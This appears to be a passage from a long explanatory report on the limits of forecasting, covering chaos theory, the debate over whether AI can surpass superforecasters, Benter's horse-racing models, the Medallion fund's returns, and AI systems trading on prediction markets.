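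The researchers found much the same for the opening-weekend takings of 97 films. Forecasts from a play-money market were typically off by a factor of about 1.9, and those from a formula based on the number of screens and web searches for each film by about 2.0. The gap was 6% on the logarithmic scale they used. They concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

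A gap of 3% can be valuable in betting. With the football forecasts expressed as probabilities, the typical error is 0.46 for the market and 0.47 for the formula. Squaring these errors gives a difference of roughly 0.01 in Brier score, which is the penalty for being 10 percentage points off. A bettor who used the market's forecasts and could bet at odds set by the formula would double their money in about 35 bets. Goel and colleagues concede that small differences can add up in betting and high-speed trading, but they doubt that such differences matter in politics or business, where the important decisions are rare and depend on much besides the forecast.

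Daniel Reeves, one of the paper's authors, still holds this view. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a July 2026 post, he writes that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. He expects AI forecasters to become slightly better than the best humans over the next couple of years, though he expects AI to far surpass people at most other tasks.

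### Chaos and pinball

The comparison with the weather comes from chaos theory, which studies systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that detailed weather simulations are less accurate than local historical averages when forecasting more than about ten days ahead. They argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, however great.

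The research group AI Impacts calculates how far ahead a ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. The ball bounces between three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Because the bumpers are curved, a small error in the ball's position changes the angle at which it leaves, and the error grows about fivefold by the time the ball reaches the next bumper. If a player knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the error is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out knowing the starting position much more precisely, so no amount of intelligence would improve the prediction.

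Better measurement helps only a little here, because a player has to know the ball's starting position five times as precisely to predict one more bounce. But people may still be far from the limit. By the same calculation, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after three or four bounces, and perfect measurement would let them predict more than three times as far ahead.

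We also don't know how closely politics resembles pinball. Heninger and Johnson say it is an open question whether the human brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty. They add that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, which is why climate averages are useful.

Good pinball players also avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp. A group with a good forecaster could similarly act only on the questions where the forecasts are most informative.

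### Alexander's reply

In August 2026 Scott Alexander answered Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, giving about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at forecasting. His main objection is that people design sport to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch if the result were obvious. Even when the best team plays the worst, the favourite may have only a 90% chance, whereas a forecaster can be 99% sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

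The markets' advantage also looks larger next to what other information is worth. Knowing the two teams' records reduced the typical error in the football study by 0.8 points compared with knowing only which team was at home. The market took off another 0.4, half as much again. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They repeated the comparison on the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record, and the formula still came within half a point of the markets. Films are also a problem for Alexander's argument, since nobody designs their box-office revenue to be unpredictable.

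Alexander compares forecasting in sport and geopolitics. A forecaster who says 50% for every football game gets a Brier score of 0.25, and the markets beat that by 0.04. On Metaculus questions, many of them geopolitical, Alexander puts the professionals' advantage over the same baseline at 0.13, about three times the improvement that the football results might suggest was possible.

But 50% is a poor baseline if most questions resolve the same way. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of AI forecasts on prediction-market questions, points out that a constant forecast can then score well just by matching the overall frequency. If 20% of the Metaculus questions resolved as yes, a forecaster who said 20% every time would score 0.16, only 0.04 worse than the professionals' 0.12. So part of the threefold difference may come from most questions resolving the same way. The comparison also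 shows how much error people have already removed, which is little help in estimating how much they could still remove.

To estimate how far AI could surpass the best human forecasters, Alexander uses a Metaculus-based scale on which GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. The best AI forecasters score about 30 and the professionals 35. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally accurate forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. Alexander then takes three past advances, which he calls anchors, and estimates what AI would score if it improved on the best humans by a similar amount.

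- If AI improved on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple formulas in the 2010 study, it would reach 56.
- If it beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals, it would reach 65.
- The chess anchor gives 85. The best chess programs can now give a top player a head start of 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. A three-pawn lead is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds roughly three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

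Alexander acknowledges that this estimate is rough. He guessed some of the scores, partly with help from AI, and the result depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. That score, 50, comes from the team's own track record page, and a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. At 40, Samotsvety's lead over the professionals shrinks from 15 points to 5, the Samotsvety anchor falls from 65 to 45, and the chess anchor falls to about 55. More fundamentally, the size of an advance in chess or film forecasting is weak evidence about how predictable wars are.

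### What a 54% forecast would be worth

To make the scores easier to interpret, Alexander imagines a market whose traders are somewhere between the professionals and Samotsvety in skill. A contract trades at 50%, and the event happens. On average, an AI would have forecast 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which of the three ceilings it had reached. Alexander calls this an improvement of 4 to 12 percentage points and admits it might sound disappointing.

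Giving the events that happen an average probability of 54% is a much larger edge than it sounds, because the AI doesn't know in advance which events will happen. To be calibrated, it must make a range of forecasts on both sides of 50%. If it said 54% for every event that was going to happen and 46% for every event that wasn't, its 54% forecasts would come true every time, rather than 54% of the time.

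The spread of those forecasts follows from a short calculation. Let p be the AI's forecast on a question priced at 50%, and assume that such events happen half the time, so that p also averages 0.5. If the AI is calibrated, high forecasts are overrepresented among the events that happen, in proportion to p, and the average forecast for those events is

E[p | event] = E[p²] / E[p] = (0.25 + Var(p)) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2 Var(p).

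If this equals 0.54, the variance is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the AI's forecasts typically differ from the price by about 14 points. For example, they might be 64% half the time and 36% the other half.

The variance is also the amount by which the AI beats the market's Brier score. A gain of 0.02 is about twelve times the 0.0016 gain from correcting a 4-point error. The table's last column assumes full Kelly stakes, no fees and a price that doesn't move.

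| Anchor | Average forecast when the event happens | Gain in Brier score | Typical distance from the price | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over formulas | 54% | 0.02 | 14 points | 17 |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 56% | 0.03 | 17 points | 11 |
| Chess programs over top players | 62% | 0.06 | 24 points | 6 |

A bettor with a true 4-point edge would need 216 bets to double their money. The advantage of a larger edge is smaller for a single decision. Suppose a group can pay 50 for a chance to win 100. A forecaster who puts that chance at either 64% or 36% is worth 7 to the group, and one who puts it at either 54% or 46% is worth 2.

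In the football data, the home team's actual winning rate had a standard deviation of 0.14 among games sorted by the simple formula's forecasts. So even at the lowest of Alexander's ceilings, the AI would have about the same advantage over the market as someone who knows both teams' records has over someone who knows only which team is at home.

All this assumes that the AI is calibrated. A forecaster who said 54% for everything would also average 54% on the events that happened, and would be useless. The result also depends on which kind of average Alexander meant, since the post doesn't show how he converted scores into percentages. If 54% is a geometric average of the probabilities the AI gave to what happened, as a conversion from log scores would suggest, the typical distance from the price rises to about 19 points.

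None of these forecasters would come close to knowing the future. On a question priced at 50%, even the AI at the chess anchor would have a Brier score of 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasts are usually less accurate for events further in the future, but greater skill can partly make up for this. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that, over the four years of the project's tournament, superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters predicting 100 days ahead.

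An edge is probably largest when the event is a moderate time away. Close to the event, everyone can see what is coming. The superforecasters' lead over trained teams was smaller in a question's last week than in its first. Very far ahead, today's information is almost no help in predicting the outcome, and *On the Limits of Prediction* proves that no method can then do much better than quoting the base rate.

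How quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead depends on the subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, calls it surprising that they could still do so 25 years out. Specialists had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster on those questions.

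Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. Their samples of forecasters were small, and the forecasters worked in a hurry. The results also depended on a few events. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and it vanished when they assumed there had been a nuclear war.

Market prices can make the distant future look less predictable than it is. During 2025, traders on Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Few of them can have thought there was a 4% chance that he would. Buyers wouldn't pay a full dollar because they had to lock up their money for most of the year, and the discount gave them a return of about 4%. Near-certain contracts like this one trade at larger discounts the longer they have to run. In *When Certainty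 Is Not Worth It*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) found that allowing for the cost of tying up money removed roughly 48–88% of that pattern.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) found in an experiment that a long wait made final prices 0.72 percentage points less accurate. Paying traders interest reduced the drop in accuracy to 0.12 points. A forecaster who spots a mispriced long-term contract may therefore earn little more by trading on it than by leaving the money in a bank.

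Short-term questions are also hard to compare with long-term ones, because people ask about different things in each. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav found that forecasts on any given question improved as its resolution date approached, but that questions with longer to run were not clearly harder.

### What would settle the dispute

In July 2026, Alexander estimated that AI forecasters were gaining 0.9 points a month on the Metaculus scale. At that rate, the best AI systems would go from 30 to about 52 in two years, well past the professionals and close to the lowest of the three original ceilings. If they stall between 35 and 40, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. Alexander expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

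Metaculus's contests between AI systems and professionals should make it possible to distinguish these outcomes. On questions where the professionals are at 50%, a Brier advantage of 0.02 would give the AI team a head-to-head score of about +4. The spring 2026 result had a margin of error of ±3.6 points, so a 4-point lead might not show up in one season. Six seasons, with about 600 questions, would cut the margin of error to about ±1.5. An advantage of 0.06 would give a score of about +12 and would probably show up in a single season. Both leads would be smaller on questions with a more obvious answer.

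The overall score could still mislead, because the prediction is about geopolitical events. The AI team was already ahead on numerical questions in spring, so it could take the overall lead through economic data alone. Narayanan and Kapoor allow people simple automated tools, but if the professionals consulted a leading AI model, the contest would be between AI systems. A fair test would use geopolitical questions and teams of professionals working without such models. It could also ask each question at several times before the outcome is known. If AI forecasts made 300 days ahead were as accurate as the professionals' forecasts made 100 days ahead, human forecasters can't have been near the limit.

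A plateau would be harder to interpret than a clear AI lead. AI systems might stall because their developers train them in similar ways or because they all read the same news. The case for a real ceiling would be stronger if systems built on different models and different information levelled off at the same accuracy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein structures, where people got stuck at about 40% accuracy, a human limit that DeepMind's AlphaFold passed by reaching about 90%. But a given protein generally folds into the same shape every time, so there was a fixed answer to predict. The result of an election two years away may not yet be settled, and a long plateau on questions like that would be better evidence of a real limit.

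## Small edges that compounded: Hong Kong horse racing and the Medallion fund

A forecaster who is only slightly better than everyone else can make a fortune by betting often enough. From the late 1980s two rival teams of gamblers used statistical models to win hundreds of millions of dollars on horse races, most of it in Hong Kong. Over roughly the same period the Medallion fund, run by the American investment firm Renaissance Technologies, earned some of the highest returns on record from short-term trading. The teams and the fund grew quickly at first by reinvesting their winnings, but later reached a size at which staking more money would have added little profit.

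### Modelling a horse race

Bill Benter dropped out of a physics degree to count cards in Las Vegas. By the mid-1980s, a detective agency had put him on a blacklist that it sent to casinos, so he needed a new game. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gambler Who Cracked the Horse-Racing Code* (2018) tells how he and Alan Woods, an Australian former actuary, chose Hong Kong. People there bet more on horses than the entire United States did, and by the 1990s they were betting about $10 billion a year.

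In Hong Kong, all the bets of one type on a race go into a pool. The Jockey Club, which has a monopoly, keeps about 17%, and the winners share the rest in proportion to their stakes. The odds depend on how much money is on each horse. If a fifth of the pool is on one horse, each winning dollar returns 0.83/0.20 = $4.15, and backers break even only if that horse wins 24.1% of the time. A bettor who knows its true chance is 22% has a better estimate than the crowd's 20%, but would still lose money on average by backing it.

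Benter built on a method from Bolton and Chapman's *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*. It gives each horse a strength V, which is a weighted sum of facts about the horse, the jockey and the race. The chance that horse i wins is then

P(i) = exp(V(i)) / Σ exp(V(j)),

where the sum runs over all the horses in the race. Statisticians call this a multinomial logit model. A horse that is one point stronger than another is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to win. A computer finds the weights that would have given past winners the highest probabilities, which amounts to maximising the log score. Bolton and Chapman used data from 200 races and thought that small bets might make a profit if they avoided long shots.

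Benter hired two women to type in the results of thousands of races, which took nine months. His early model used only about 20 facts per horse and sometimes made bizarre predictions, which Woods corrected by hand. By the end of their first season, in summer 1986, they had lost $120,000 of their $150,000. They then fell out over how to share future profits, and Benter spent two years running a blackjack team in Atlantic City to raise more money.

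Benter returned in 1988 with a few hundred thousand dollars and an improved model. By his own account, he won $600,000 in the first year and lost a little in the second. He found useful data largely by trial and error. The number of days since a horse's last race improved the forecasts, but years of temperature records, which he had copied by hand in an English archive, made no difference.

### Adding the crowd's odds

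Benter's model lacked much of what other bettors knew. Some of them had seen the horses that day or talked to people at the stables, and their bets moved the odds. A bettor who relies on a model alone will bet most heavily where its estimates differ most from the odds, and in those cases the model has often missed something.

Benter solved this by treating the odds as data. His 1994 report, reprinted in 2008 as *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, describes how to combine them with a model in a second logit formula. If the model gives horse i a chance f(i), and the crowd's money implies a chance π(i), the combined chance is

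c(i) = exp(α ln f(i) + β ln π(i)) / Σ exp(α ln f(j) + β ln π(j)).

This multiplies f(i) raised to the power α by π(i) raised to the power β, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The weights α and β again come from past races. These should be races that weren't used to build the model, because otherwise the model would look more reliable than it is. If the model contains nothing that the crowd doesn't already know, α comes out near zero.

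Take a race with three horses. The crowd's estimates of their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, the model's are 40%, 30% and 30%, and both weights are 0.5. The combined chances are about 45%, 30% and 25%. If a $1 bet on the third horse pays $4.15, someone who trusts the model alone would expect a profit of 24.5%. With the combined estimate, which is 24.7% before rounding, the expected profit is only 2.5%.

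Because of this mistake, someone who believed the model and followed the Kelly criterion would also stake too much, 7.8% of their money instead of 0.8%. At that stake, their money would shrink by about 0.7% per bet in the long run.

For this reason Benter judged a model by how much it improved on the odds. He measured fit on a scale where 0 means giving every horse the same chance and 1 means always being certain of the winner, and compared the combined forecast with the odds alone. In a race with twelve horses, a gain of 0.02 on this scale is worth about 0.05 in log score. That would be an excellent growth rate per race if the club took no cut, but a bettor who spread all their money across the field would lose 0.19 per race to the club's 17%. The profit has to come from backing only the few horses that the crowd underrates by more than the club's share.

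Benter considered adding the odds his most important innovation. In 1990–91 he won about $3 million, and by June 1997 he was more than $50 million ahead for the season. Over those six years his annual winnings grew by about 60% a year. He also hired staff and eventually tracked more than 120 facts about each horse, so the formula doesn't explain all of the growth. The early figures come from Benter's memory, though Bloomberg Businessweek checked what it could against documents and dozens of interviews.

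### How a bet worsens its own odds

In a shared pool, every dollar on a horse reduces what that horse pays. Let W be the total pool, H the money already on the horse, t the club's share and p the horse's true chance. The expected profit from betting x is

x × [p(1 − t)(W + x)/(H + x) − 1].

Suppose the pool is $1 million, the crowd has bet $100,000 on a horse, and the horse's true chance of winning is 14%. Before anyone else bets, a win would return $8.30 for each dollar bet, so the expected profit on a very small bet is 16.2%.

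| Bet | Payout per dollar | Expected profit per dollar | Total expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $8.23 | 15.2% | $152 |
| $5,000 | $7.94 | 11.2% | $561 |
| $8,780 | $7.70 | 7.8% | $681 |
| $15,000 | $7.33 | 2.6% | $384 |
| $18,330 | $7.14 | 0% | $0 |

The best bet size is less than 1% of the pool, and at that size the profit on each dollar has fallen by about half. This is the capacity of the edge in this race, so a richer bettor can't make more from it.

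A poorer bettor should stake less. Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor would stake about 2.2% of their money on this horse if the bet didn't affect the odds, so someone with less than about $400,000 would bet less than $8,780. A syndicate's stakes and winnings grow with its wealth until the size of the pool limits its bets, after which extra wealth makes little difference. Even in the season when Benter was $50 million ahead, his gain was only about 0.5% of the roughly $10 billion that people bet each year.

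Competition uses up the same capacity. If a second team has an equally good model and each team chooses its best stake given the other's, each bets about $6,000 in this example and expects to make $300. With ten such teams, each expects to make about $21. Together they make $213, less than a third of what one team could make alone. The rest goes to ordinary bettors on other horses, who now get slightly better odds.

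### How the Jockey Club and other gamblers responded

The Jockey Club at first welcomed Benter as one of its best customers and installed a terminal that let his computers place bets directly. But his winnings came from other gamblers, and the club worried that they would stop betting if they found out. In June 1997 it removed the terminal and stopped both Benter and Woods from betting by phone.

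Benter got round the ban by using printed betting slips. He put laptops and printers in a hotel room opposite a betting shop, printed the slips minutes before each race, and ran across the road to feed them into a machine. Other teams did the same elsewhere in the city. This was slow and risky, but almost as profitable as before. Woods sent people to the racecourse with bags of cash, and later fled to the Philippines when the tax authority asked for a list of his investors.

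The club lifted the ban in late 2001. It had also responded to the syndicates by publishing large amounts of racing data on its website and colouring its odds boards to show sudden large bets, so that ordinary gamblers could see which horses the syndicates were backing.

The methods spread. Woods kept a copy of Benter's original code and hired programmers to develop it. Staff moved between the two teams, and some left to start their own. Benter also gave talks and published his report, which became a manual for later gamblers. By around 2000, competition was cutting into profits in Hong Kong, and Benter was making more of his money at American racetracks. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that a market's golden age is when it has few computer players and whoever has the best system can have a huge advantage.

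Benter estimates that his operations have made close to $1 billion, some of which went to partners. Woods left about US$800 million when he died in 2008. Benter's success did not carry over to baseball, where he spent three summers in the early 1990s working on a model and only broke even.

### The Medallion fund

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies, which has run Medallion since 1988. The firm is secretive, and most of what outsiders know comes from Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), which is based on interviews with Simons and dozens of current and former employees. The book reports average returns from 1988 to 2018 of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* adds that the fund had no losing years before fees.

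The professor in that headline is Bradford Cornell, who in 2019 compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who always knew when to be in or out of the stock market. LeCompte reports in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* that this investor would have made 39.8% a year. Cornell calculated Medallion's compound return at 63.3% a year. The fund earned this from thousands of short-term positions, some of which gained when prices rose and others when they fell. The comparison favors Medallion because the imaginary investor doesn't borrow.

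At 63.3% a year, $1 million would have grown to about $4 trillion in 31 years. Nobody made anything like that, because Renaissance limited the fund's size and paid out much of the profit. The 63.3% is the fund's annual return on the money it held at the time. An investor who had to withdraw the profits and reinvest them elsewhere would have built wealth much more slowly.

Borrowing also raised the returns. Zuckerman reports that contracts with banks let Medallion hold about $12.50 of investments for each dollar of its own, and sometimes nearly $20. At $12.50, a 66% return on the fund's own money is about 5.3% on its total investments, ignoring interest. If it replaced its holdings 100 times a year, it would be making about 0.05% on each trade.

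With margins this thin, a fund that buys $10 million of shares and pushes the price up by 0.05% in the process loses its whole gain. Large bets have a similar effect in the racing pool, but the fund also moves prices against itself when it sells. A larger fund could hold less profitable positions or hold the same ones for longer, but its average return would fall.

Renaissance acted as if it knew this. It closed Medallion to new outside investors in 1993, bought out the last of them in 2005, and kept the fund at around $10 billion in later years. By then it was charging 5% of assets and 44% of profits, far more than most hedge funds. At those fees, Renaissance had a strong reason to keep outsiders' money if it could have invested it equally well.

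The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes Zuckerman's explanation of the returns, which emphasises cheap borrowing. Lenders lent to Medallion cheaply because its returns were so steady. Zuckerman also credits better data, talented staff, a focus on trades that were neither very fast nor very slow, and a willingness to limit the fund's size. He finds the returns remarkable but less puzzling than Cornell does.

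### Being right 50.75% of the time

Robert Mercer, one of Renaissance's senior executives, reportedly told a friend that the firm was right 50.75% of the time, and that it was possible to make billions that way. The remark comes from Zuckerman's book and has spread widely through summaries such as Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman* (2021). Because it is second-hand, the two decimal places deserve little weight. Zuckerman himself writes, more vaguely, that the firm makes money on barely more than half its trades. A success rate also leaves out the size of the gains and losses, but this one is useful for working out what a very small edge could achieve.

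The standard tool for this is the "fundamental law of active management", which Richard Grinold published in 1989 and which the CFA Institute (2026) still covers in its curriculum for investment professionals. Michaud, Esch and Michaud (2019), in *Estimation Error and the “Fundamental Law of Active Management”*, state it as

IR ≈ IC × √BR.

The information ratio (IR) is a manager's average return above a benchmark divided by how much that extra return varies. The information coefficient (IC) measures skill as the correlation between forecasts and results. Breadth (BR) is the number of independent bets the manager makes in a year.

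The square root comes from the way luck averages out. Suppose a trader wins or loses 1 on each bet and is right 50.75% of the time. The average gain per bet is 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015, which in this simple case is also the correlation between forecasts and results. Over N bets, the expected gain is 0.015N. Luck typically shifts the total by about √N, because wins and losses partly cancel, so the ratio of expected gain to luck is about 0.015√N.

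| Independent bets a year | Information ratio | Approximate chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 1 in a million |

A trader who makes 100,000 bets a year almost never has a losing year, but with only 10 bets a year, the same skill is hardly distinguishable from tossing a coin. It takes about 18,000 bets for the expected gain to reach twice the typical gain or loss from luck. That is about two months of trading at 100,000 bets a year, and about 1,800 years at 10.

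Greater skill can make up for only part of this difference. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a correlation of 0.4, about 27 times Mercer's figure, but with ten bets a year their information ratio would still be only about 1.3, and they would be wrong more often than right in about one year in twenty. A head of government who makes ten major foreign-policy decisions a year would need to forecast far better than Renaissance to get results nearly as steady.

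The figure of 0.015 also depends on the sizes of the returns and the strength of the forecasts, which the success rate doesn't measure. If returns follow a bell curve and the forecasts are equally confident about every trade, the correlation between forecasts and returns is about 0.012. If the forecasts vary in strength and also follow a bell curve, it is about 0.024. For 100,000 bets, these correlations give an information ratio between 3.8 and 7.5, if the bets really are independent.

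### When bets are not independent

Taken literally, the remark implies absurdly high returns. A bettor who is right 50.75% of the time at even money should stake 1.5% of their money on each bet. Making 100,000 such bets one after another over a year would multiply the bettor's money by about 77,000. Medallion's returns were far lower, partly because it could not invest unlimited sums and partly because it held many positions at once. Those positions can't have been fully independent. For example, two oil companies' shares tend to move together, so buying both is closer to making one large bet than two separate ones.

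Very small correlations matter when there are so many bets. If every pair of bets has a correlation of r, then N bets are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at just 0.001, 100,000 bets are worth about 990, and the information ratio falls from 4.7 to 0.47. However many bets the trader adds, they can never be worth more than 1,000.

Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, prove a similar limit for managers who choose shares by a few common characteristics. A manager who buys 500 shares because they all look cheap relative to profits is making something closer to one bet than 500. The original law avoided this problem by assuming that the part of a share's return not explained by the benchmark was unrelated to other shares' returns. *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management* (2006) drops that assumption and derives equations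 of the same basic form, but breadth is no longer the number of shares.

The law also assumes that skill stays the same as the number of bets grows. Michaud and colleagues think this is usually wrong, because managers use their best information first. An analyst who has to cover twice as many companies will know less about each. If doubling the number of bets cuts average skill by 30%, the information ratio doesn't rise at all. Trading more often has the same problem, since someone who relies on quarterly accounts learns little from looking at them every day.

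Michaud and colleagues reject the comparison textbooks often use to explain the law, between an investor and a casino with a small advantage on every spin of the roulette wheel. A casino knows its advantage exactly, but an investor has to estimate theirs from past prices, and it may disappear or turn into a disadvantage. They cite a 1981 simulation in which an investor used five years of monthly returns to choose what looked like the best mix of twenty shares. On average, these mixes achieved only a quarter of the best possible return for their risk. Buying equal amounts of all twenty did much better.

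Changes in skill over time also limit results. Qian and Hua's *Active Risk and Information Ratio* argues that a better estimate of the information ratio is average skill divided by how much skill varies. A trader whose correlation averages 0.015 but typically varies by 0.015 from year to year would have a ratio of about 1, no matter how many trades they made.

These criticisms apply less to Medallion than to most funds. Michaud and colleagues allow for exceptions where traders can keep up their skill and trade at almost no cost, and Medallion's record suggests that it came unusually close to meeting those conditions. Its short-term positions constantly gave it new bets, and by betting on some shares to rise and others to fall, it could cancel out much of the overall market's movement.

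### The same firm's public funds

Renaissance also runs funds that outsiders can invest in, including Institutional Equities and Institutional Diversified Alpha. They manage much more money than a Medallion-style strategy could, and they hold their positions for longer. Because the same firm provides the researchers and computers, comparing these funds with Medallion helps to separate general talent from the advantages of fast trading at a limited size.

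In 2016, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), the public funds returned 21.5% and 10.7% after fees, while Medallion returned 25% after much higher fees. Morningstar calls this a relatively slow year for Medallion. The gap widened in early 2020 as the pandemic upset markets, reaching 17 to 19 percentage points by mid-April, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*. Over the full year, Medallion gained about 76% before fees, while the public funds lost between roughly a fifth and a third. Cornell calls the public funds' longer record "relatively mundane".

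The fundamental law predicts a large gap between fast and slow funds even if they are equally skilled. A fund that replaces its positions every few days can make about 100 rounds of bets a year, while one that holds them for three months can make four. With 25 times the breadth, the faster fund has five times the information ratio. Its steadier returns also let it borrow more, which widens the gap in profits.

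The comparison is imperfect because Renaissance has every reason to keep its best ideas for Medallion, which belongs to its own staff, and Medallion borrows far more. Short-term price movements may also be easier to predict than longer ones. Even so, one of the most successful forecasting firms in history has not managed to earn similar returns on much larger sums or from longer-term forecasts.

### The ones that failed

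Benter and Renaissance are famous because they succeeded, and people who tried something similar and failed have mostly left no record. Estimating what a small edge would earn requires knowing how many failed, but nobody seems to have counted the unsuccessful betting syndicates and quantitative funds.

The closest evidence is *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (1994), which followed 237 newsletters from 1980 to 1992. Each recommended how to divide money between shares and cash. Only a small number did better than holding a portfolio of the same riskiness, and among so many newsletters some would have done so by luck. Most of these writers probably had neither Benter's data nor Simons's staff, so the study suggests only that real skill is much rarer than apparent skill, which is common.

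If the reported returns are right, luck is not a plausible explanation for Medallion's record. Suppose 1,000 funds had no skill, and each had an even chance of making a profit in any year. On average, about one of them would make a profit ten years in a row, but the chance that any would do so for 31 straight years is about one in two million. If each fund had a 70% chance of a profit every year, which is closer to the record of ordinary shares, the chance would still be only about 1.6%, even without considering how large Medallion's profits were.

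A fund with real skill can still fail. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, made large profits for several years and then lost more than $4 billion in a few months in 1998. Nick Patterson, who worked at Renaissance, thought Long-Term Capital's basic mistake was believing its models were true. In a passage that Novel Investor quotes, he says Renaissance treated its own models as describing only some aspects of reality.

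Benter nearly became one of the forgotten failures himself. In the summer of 1986 he and Woods had a fifth of their money left, and nobody he asked in Las Vegas would give him more to bet on horses. He could continue only because he knew how to win at blackjack, where a card counter can calculate the edge in advance.

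## AI systems betting on prediction markets

The best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, but to make money on a prediction market they have to be more accurate than the price. This is often harder, because the price combines the judgements of many traders, some of whom are expert forecasters or use AI themselves. AI systems have mostly lost money in public tests, though a few private traders report large profits, including a startup founder who says his AI turned $35 into $2 million.

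### Accuracy and profit

Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, which compares AI forecasts with prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market. They use a short example to prove that a less accurate forecaster can earn more. An event has a true chance of 60%, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents. Forecaster A puts the chance at 45% and forecaster B at 90%. Their expected Brier scores are

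A: 0.6 × 0.55² + 0.4 × 0.45² = 0.2625

B: 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.90² = 0.33.

Forecaster A has a better score than forecaster B, but A's forecast is below the contract's price, so A bets against the event and loses an average of 10 cents per contract. B's forecast is further from the true probability, but both are above the price, so B bets on the event and gains an average of 10 cents per contract.

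B makes money only if the bets are small. Someone who believed B's 90% and followed the Kelly criterion would stake 80% of their money each time and, in the long run, lose about a quarter of their money per bet. Someone who followed A in the same way would stake 10% and lose about 2.5% per bet.

Prophet Arena's results show a similar gap between accuracy and profit. On 1,367 events that ended by October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have earned by betting $1 on whichever side of each contract looked like better value. GPT-5 would have got back 94 cents per dollar. None of the 23 models and variants would have broken even, although the best would have got back 98 cents, close enough that chance could explain the shortfall.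 Applying the same rule to the market's own probabilities would have returned 90 cents, so much of the models' loss probably came from the gap between buying and selling prices.

Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was still far off. Closer to the event, traders reacted to news faster than the models did, and the market became more accurate. A bettor who wants to use the early advantage has to tie up money for longer.

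### Combining a forecast with the price

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater, is one of the most detailed published comparisons between an AI forecaster and market prices. In the system it describes, ten AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising agent runs further searches to settle their disagreements. Because language models tend to hedge, a final step moves the forecast away from 50%.

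| Brier scores | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 498 questions | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, 76 market questions only | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Liquid markets, 1,610 questions | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

The system was as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, and both were much more accurate than the market prices there. But some of those prices come from sites where nobody bets real money. On actively traded contracts about politics, economics and technology, the market price was more accurate than the system by 0.015.

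Even so, the system's forecasts were useful when combined with the market price. The most accurate combination gave the price a weight of 0.67 and the forecast a weight of 0.33, and scored 0.106, better than either alone. Benter had combined his model with the racing odds in much the same way.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, explain how a worse forecast can improve a better one. Let d be the forecast minus the price, and e the price minus the outcome. Moving a share λ of the way from the price to the forecast changes the Brier score by

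2λ E[de] + λ² E[d²].

The best λ is −E[de]/E[d²], which improves the score by λ² E[d²]. A forecast therefore helps if its disagreements with the price tend to be in the direction of the outcome, even when they are much too large.

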